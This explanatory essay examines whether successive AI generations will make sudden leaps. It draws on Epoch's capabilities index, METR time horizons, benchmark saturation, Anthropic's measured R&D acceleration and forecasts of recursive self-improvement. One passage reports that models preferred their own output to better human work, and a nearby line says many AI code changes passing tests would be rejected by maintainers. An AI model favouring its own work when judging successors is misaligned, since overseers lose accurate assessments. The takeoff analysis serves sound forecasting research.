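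Culture and better brains could both explain the jump in human ability. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that gradual changes can have a sudden effect. Hominid brains became slightly larger and better over many small steps, without gaining a special new part for engineering. At some point they were good enough at communication, or abstract thought, or several things together, for knowledge to start accumulating. In such a case, one of several equal steps in brain design could produce a far larger gain in results than the others. Nobody knows which ability made the difference in humans, so we can't tell whether there is another such point or where it would be.

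### Are humans universal thinkers?

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. In his view, only speed and memory limit them, and tools can extend both. If he is right, there is no further threshold for a greater-than-human intelligence to cross.

Sullivan made a similar case on the Extropians list in July 1998. A universal Turing machine is a very simple imaginary computer that can do any calculation another computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow its rules, so Sullivan argued that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer", with the condition "Unless we run out of memory". He expected superintelligences to be bigger and faster than people but still understandable, even if the understanding was out of date by the time it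 came. Hanson (1998) agreed in *Incomprehensible Minds* that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important. Leitl answered that a mind he could understand would be his peer, not a superintelligence, so the disagreement was partly about what "superintelligence" means.

The claim that humans are universal needs a condition about time as well as memory. By Yudkowsky's estimate, a 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ steps in a day. A person doing one step a second would need about three million years to do the same work, and might understand none of it. Someone who cannot learn linear algebra could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann with an endless supply of paper, and would still not know any linear algebra. Yudkowsky added that an immortal mouse would also be universal by this standard, so the standard cannot explain what is special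 about humans.

Defenders of universality can reply that nobody could teach a mouse the rules of a Turing machine, whereas people invented them. This reply fairly distinguishes what a brain could compute from what a mind can learn. But people differ greatly in what they can learn, so if universality is all or nothing, either only some humans have it or no individual human does.

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asks whether there is a level of ability at which a learning program can improve itself without limit, and suggests that this threshold lies within the human range. Chimpanzees are below it, since they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. The average person may fall just short, while the scientific community, which has no obvious limit on what it can learn, is above it. Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done, while one with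 an IQ of 140 would improve exponentially. In that case AI would cross the threshold before it surpassed the best humans, and the first step beyond them would not differ from later ones in this respect.

Another argument for universality is that the world seems comprehensible. If human thought had fixed limits, according to *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, people should keep running into processes that were impossible to understand, not just difficult. They do not seem to. Hall objects that people may not notice what they have no way of noticing. In favor of universality, mathematicians have learned to calculate with four-dimensional objects that nobody can picture, and this gets easier with practice.

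Working memory and speed are a more serious problem, because following an idea is much easier than finding it. Suppose an insight consists of noticing that eight out of a thousand facts fit together. Anyone shown those eight facts can check that they fit. But a thousand facts contain 2.4 × 10¹⁹ sets of eight, and checking one set per second would take a person about 760 billion years. A notebook stores the facts without showing which ones belong together. A mind that could keep all thousand in view at once might spot the pattern in an afternoon. So people could be universal in Deutsch's sense and still never have most of the ideas such a mind would have.

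The same arithmetic limits what speed alone can achieve. Each additional fact multiplies the number of sets by about a hundred. If each generation searched as blindly as its maker but a hundred times as fast, it could find patterns with only one more fact in the same time, going from eight facts to nine and then to ten. Real thinkers use hints instead of searching blindly, so a generation with better hints could do much more.

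### What the second and third steps would look like

Suppose humans score 100 and chimpanzees 60 on a made-up scale of ability. The numbers below are only examples of each pattern.

| | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great leap, then refinements | 150 | 155 | 157 |
| A modest start | 110 | 121 | 133 |
| No further threshold: range of ideas it could understand | 100 | 100 | 100 |
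| No further threshold: speed, compared with humans | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1 million times |

If the first step is a great leap, the first machine is further above humans than humans are above chimpanzees, and the second step is a tenth the size of the first. If the first step is modest and each generation improves by 10%, the fourth generation is the first to be that far above humans. If there is no further threshold, later generations reach ideas sooner, but people can still follow them given enough time and a good explanation.

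The first step alone would not settle which pattern was right, and the second and third would be more informative. A first step of 50 could be a single great leap, or part of a run of breakthroughs with another 50 to come. A first step of 10 could be a modest start, or it could come from a mind that was faster but had no new kinds of idea. The best evidence against human universality would be a method that worked reliably but that nobody could learn to follow, even with a machine patiently explaining it. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the idea was beyond people or would just take more than a lifetime to learn.

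The result also depends on how developers divide progress into generations. If humans stand at 100 and successive machines at 85, 95 and 105, every step is 10 points, but the first machine beyond humans is only 5 points above them. If a leap of 50 points took ten weeks and the developer counted each week's version as a generation, the leap would count as ten steps of about 5 points each.

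## What successive AI models show so far

The AI models of 2023 to 2026 are the nearest thing yet to a real series of generations. They surpass people in some fields but not all, so they do not settle how large the steps beyond humans will be. In mathematics, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-open problems. These models also form a looser series than the one Chalmers describes, because people still do much of the work on each model, and a new record-holder often comes from a rival company and need not descend from the model it beats.

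The gain per model, the gain per month and the share of the gain that comes from AI's own research can change independently. If a company releases models twice as often but progresses at the same rate, the gain per model halves. Spending more on computing may speed up a company's progress even if AI does none of its research.

### Gains on Epoch's index

To build the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each test, which gives the score to expect from a model at any level of ability:

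expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch estimates these together from many models' scores on overlapping sets of tests.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model whose ability improves from 145 to 155 raises its score from 27% to 73%, while one that improves from 165 to 175 raises its score only from 95% to 99%. Both gain 10 points of ability, but the second gain barely changes the score, so Epoch needs harder tests to measure better models.

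Epoch scales its Capabilities Index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The index has no maximum, and in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. This makes it better than most measures for comparing steps, but the equal spacing comes from Epoch's formula, and someone else could reasonably choose a different one.

The table shows every model that set a record on the index between September 2024 and the start of September 2026. The period begins with OpenAI's release of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The scores and dates come from Epoch AI.

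| Model | Released | Index | Step | Days since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
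| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |

The steps vary a lot but do not clearly grow or shrink. The first six average 2.3 points and the last six average 2.0. That small decline depends entirely on the jump to o1. Without it, the other five early steps average 1.5. The time between records fell more clearly, from an average of 65 days to 41.

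The measurements are also too rough to reveal a gradual trend in the size of the steps. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three times the average step. Epoch's range for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is only 2.3 points wide.

The pattern also depends on how companies number their models. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5, Claude 3 Opus 126.5, Claude Opus 4 143.0 and Claude Opus 5 161.6, so the steps grow from 7.0 to 16.5 to 18.6 points. But Anthropic released five other versions of Opus in the fourteen months between Opus 4 and Opus 5. If those count as generations, the last step becomes six irregular steps of 1.4, 5.5, 5.0, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.9 points.

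A new model may also be mainly a cheaper one. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was only slightly more intelligent than Gemini 4 Carbon but cost about 17% less per task. An index of ability would show only a very small step because it leaves out the lower cost.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires skilled people to attempt the tasks and generally counts a task's length as the average time taken by those who succeeded. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

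GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which it succeeded about half the time, averaged across tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Later models had much longer horizons. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, reached about 12 hours. The step to Opus 4.6 added nearly three times as many hours as the step to Opus 4.5, but the two multiplied the horizon by similar amounts, 2.5 and 2.1. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, which means that horizons grew by a roughly constant ratio and each step added more hours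 than the last.

When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, the recent trend of 14 points a year means the horizon grows about sevenfold each year. But an improvement on one scale does not always show up on the other. Claude Opus 4.5 had twice the horizon of GPT-5, but Epoch gives both models an index of 150.0.

The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks affects the results. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike doesn't change the ratios between their horizons. The doubling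 time might still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

METR has also run short of long tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month earlier, Timothy B. Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete.

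Ord points out that a time horizon could even become infinite without the AI surpassing people in general. The curve METR fits has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b log₂ t))),

where t is the length of the task in hours, a sets how well the model does on one-hour tasks, and b is how much harder a task gets for the model each time its length doubles. The chance is 50% when log₂ t equals a/b.

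Suppose a is 2, so the model completes 88% of one-hour tasks. If b is 0.5, its horizon is 16 hours. If b is 0.25, it is 256 hours, and if b is 0.1, it is about 120 years. If b is zero, the model completes 88% of tasks however long they are, so its success rate never falls to 50% and its horizon is infinite. Yet it still fails 12% of tasks, and it is no better at one-hour tasks than the models with a higher b. It might also be very bad at anything unlike the tasks in the set.

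### Tests with a maximum score

Most tests of AI have the opposite problem, because scores cannot exceed 100%. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The best model scored 8% on the full set when Phan and colleagues published it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That model could use tools, so the comparison is not exact.

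The gain of about 66 points in under two years cannot happen again, because only 26 points remain. Over that period, the odds of a correct answer rose about 33-fold, from 0.087 to 2.9. Another 33-fold rise would bring the score to 99.0%, a gain of 25 points, and a third would add just one point. A steady improvement in the odds therefore produces shrinking gains on the exam.

Other tests are already close to that stage. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Its successor can therefore gain at most 0.1 percentage points on the first test and nothing on the second.

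Test makers respond by writing new questions. Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on this set in October 2026. Changing the test can make the steps between models look large again, even when the models themselves haven't changed.

### The gain per month

Among models without reasoning, Epoch's record-holders improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year. With reasoning models, the average step rose from 1.3 points to 2.2, and the average wait between records fell from 80 days to 53.

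Epoch AI analysed four measures of progress and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, including its own index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a straight line two to three times as steep as before. But several curves that keep getting steeper fitted almost as well, so the public data are not yet enough to tell whether the rate of progress rose once and then held steady or is still rising.

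Public models also give a delayed picture of progress, because companies can finish training models months before releasing them. By the end of August 2026, Epoch's trend line had reached 165, but no public model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 from June, which could look like a slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training a model known as Model 2 in July and Models 3 and 4 by October, but had released none of them.

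METR studied those models and much else at Anthropic between August and October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff saw internal test scores, computing records and surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

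The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which shows progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's caveats, including that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The index may also exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

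Outsiders cannot examine most of the remaining evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, which is more credible because METR took no payment for the work and is open about its uncertainty.

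One big model could account for part of the speed-up. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a substantial jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a moderate increase in pace, to 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's evidence suggests that a jump alone doesn't explain the speed-up, but it doesn't show how much of the doubling will last.

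### AI's share of the research

METR guessed that about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, and stressed that this number was very uncertain. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace, so AI's share of total progress is smaller and depends on how much the pace increased. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the 2, or 40% of current progress. AI's share would be about 18% if the pace rose to 1.3 times the old one, and 53% if it tripled.

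Anthropic used a different definition in its estimate. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this figure. The 26% and the 40% do not contradict each other, because a model can lead a lot of routine work without adding much to progress, or greatly help a project that humans lead.

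Claimed gains in individual productivity are much larger. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

In July, METR (2026) used the amount of code researchers produced to estimate how much AI had raised their output. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. METR tried several formulas, including Cobb–Douglas, which multiplies coding and other work together after raising each to the power of its share. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output under this formula.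 All the formulas METR tried gave more than 2 times the output, but they assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

When OpenAI released *Research acceleration* in September 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often the agents finished a task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

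Those percentages, like exam scores, cannot double many more times. They also vary by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If AI research needs both kinds of work, further success at the easier kind will soon add little. This is the pattern of spurts and stalls that Cunningham and colleagues predicted.

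### Uneven gains

OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, although METR had given Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Differences between the two scales explain some of this gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. The people METR hires are also new to each task, so they take longer, possibly much longer, than an employee who already knows the project.

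The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between progress on tests and progress in useful work is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could do with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. If he is right, the steps in useful work are smaller than the steps on the tests. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, and METR has found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, though starting from very different levels.

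In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When people graded the work by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index.

None of the six models completed any task to an employee's standard, so by that measure there is no step between them. Their grades, however, show a step of 17 points between two models that the index rates equally. An index built from tests can evidently miss differences that matter a great deal to an employer. Epoch found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings, weaknesses that seldom matter when a program marks the answer. Models also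 preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a serious fault in a system that is supposed to judge its own successors. Even so, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

Code shows the same difference on a smaller scale. METR's list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*, includes a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automated tests.

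In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of this gap comes from training. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but they have no equally reliable signal for good judgement. This supports Ord's doubt that today's kinds of AI will become strong at tasks that can't be judged automatically.

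### What the extra computing buys

Computing has grown throughout this period, so none of these records shows how much a generation would improve with a fixed amount of computing. Suppose ten times as much training computing adds 10 points to a model's index, and a company's training computing grows tenfold every two years. The company would gain 5 points a year without any new ideas, and would lose that yearly gain if its training computing stopped growing. As with chess programs, steady steps may depend on exponentially growing resources.

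METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Training compute could still have contributed to progress both before and after the pace changed.

Models also use computing to answer questions. OpenAI's "Pro" models use more of it on each answer than the standard versions do, and five of the thirteen record-holders in the table above are Pro models. The Pro version outscored the standard one by 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Leaving out the Pro models increases the most recent step from 0.8 points, Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, to 3.8, its lead over the standard GPT-5.5.

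A rise in AI's share of research work can reflect higher spending on computing as well as greater ability. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and a company that doubles this budget may get more research from the same model.

AI companies' revenue has been growing faster too. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. This revenue feeds the slower loop through computing in Cunningham and colleagues' model, but growth of eightfold a year cannot last long because revenue would soon exceed the world's total income.

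### How forecasters read the record

Forecasters using the same evidence disagree by more than a decade about when AI could take over AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz took METR's findings to mean that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The article also quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extending a share that rose from 1% to 26% in six months will almost inevitably give dates this early. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already does, and Epoch's tests are a reason to doubt that.

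METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress within 12 months, but said it was not confident of this because its understanding had changed several times during the assessment. In February 2026, before this evidence was available, METR's Thomas Kwa had used a simple model to estimate that AI research would reach 99% automation in about 2032.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved up his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

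Ege Erdil, who helped produce the 2024 estimates of r, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

AI's progress in mathematics is strong evidence that it can go from mediocre to superhuman within a few years when it can check its answers. Whether it will improve as quickly at AI research depends on how much of that work can be checked the same way. An AI can test whether a change makes a program run faster, but when it decides which experiment should get a month of a company's computing, it can't check that decision until at least the end of the month.

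METR has begun to test directly how better models affect research. In a pilot it described on 30 November 2026, it randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. The two models are 7.5 points apart on Epoch's index, so a larger version of the experiment could estimate how much research speed each point adds.
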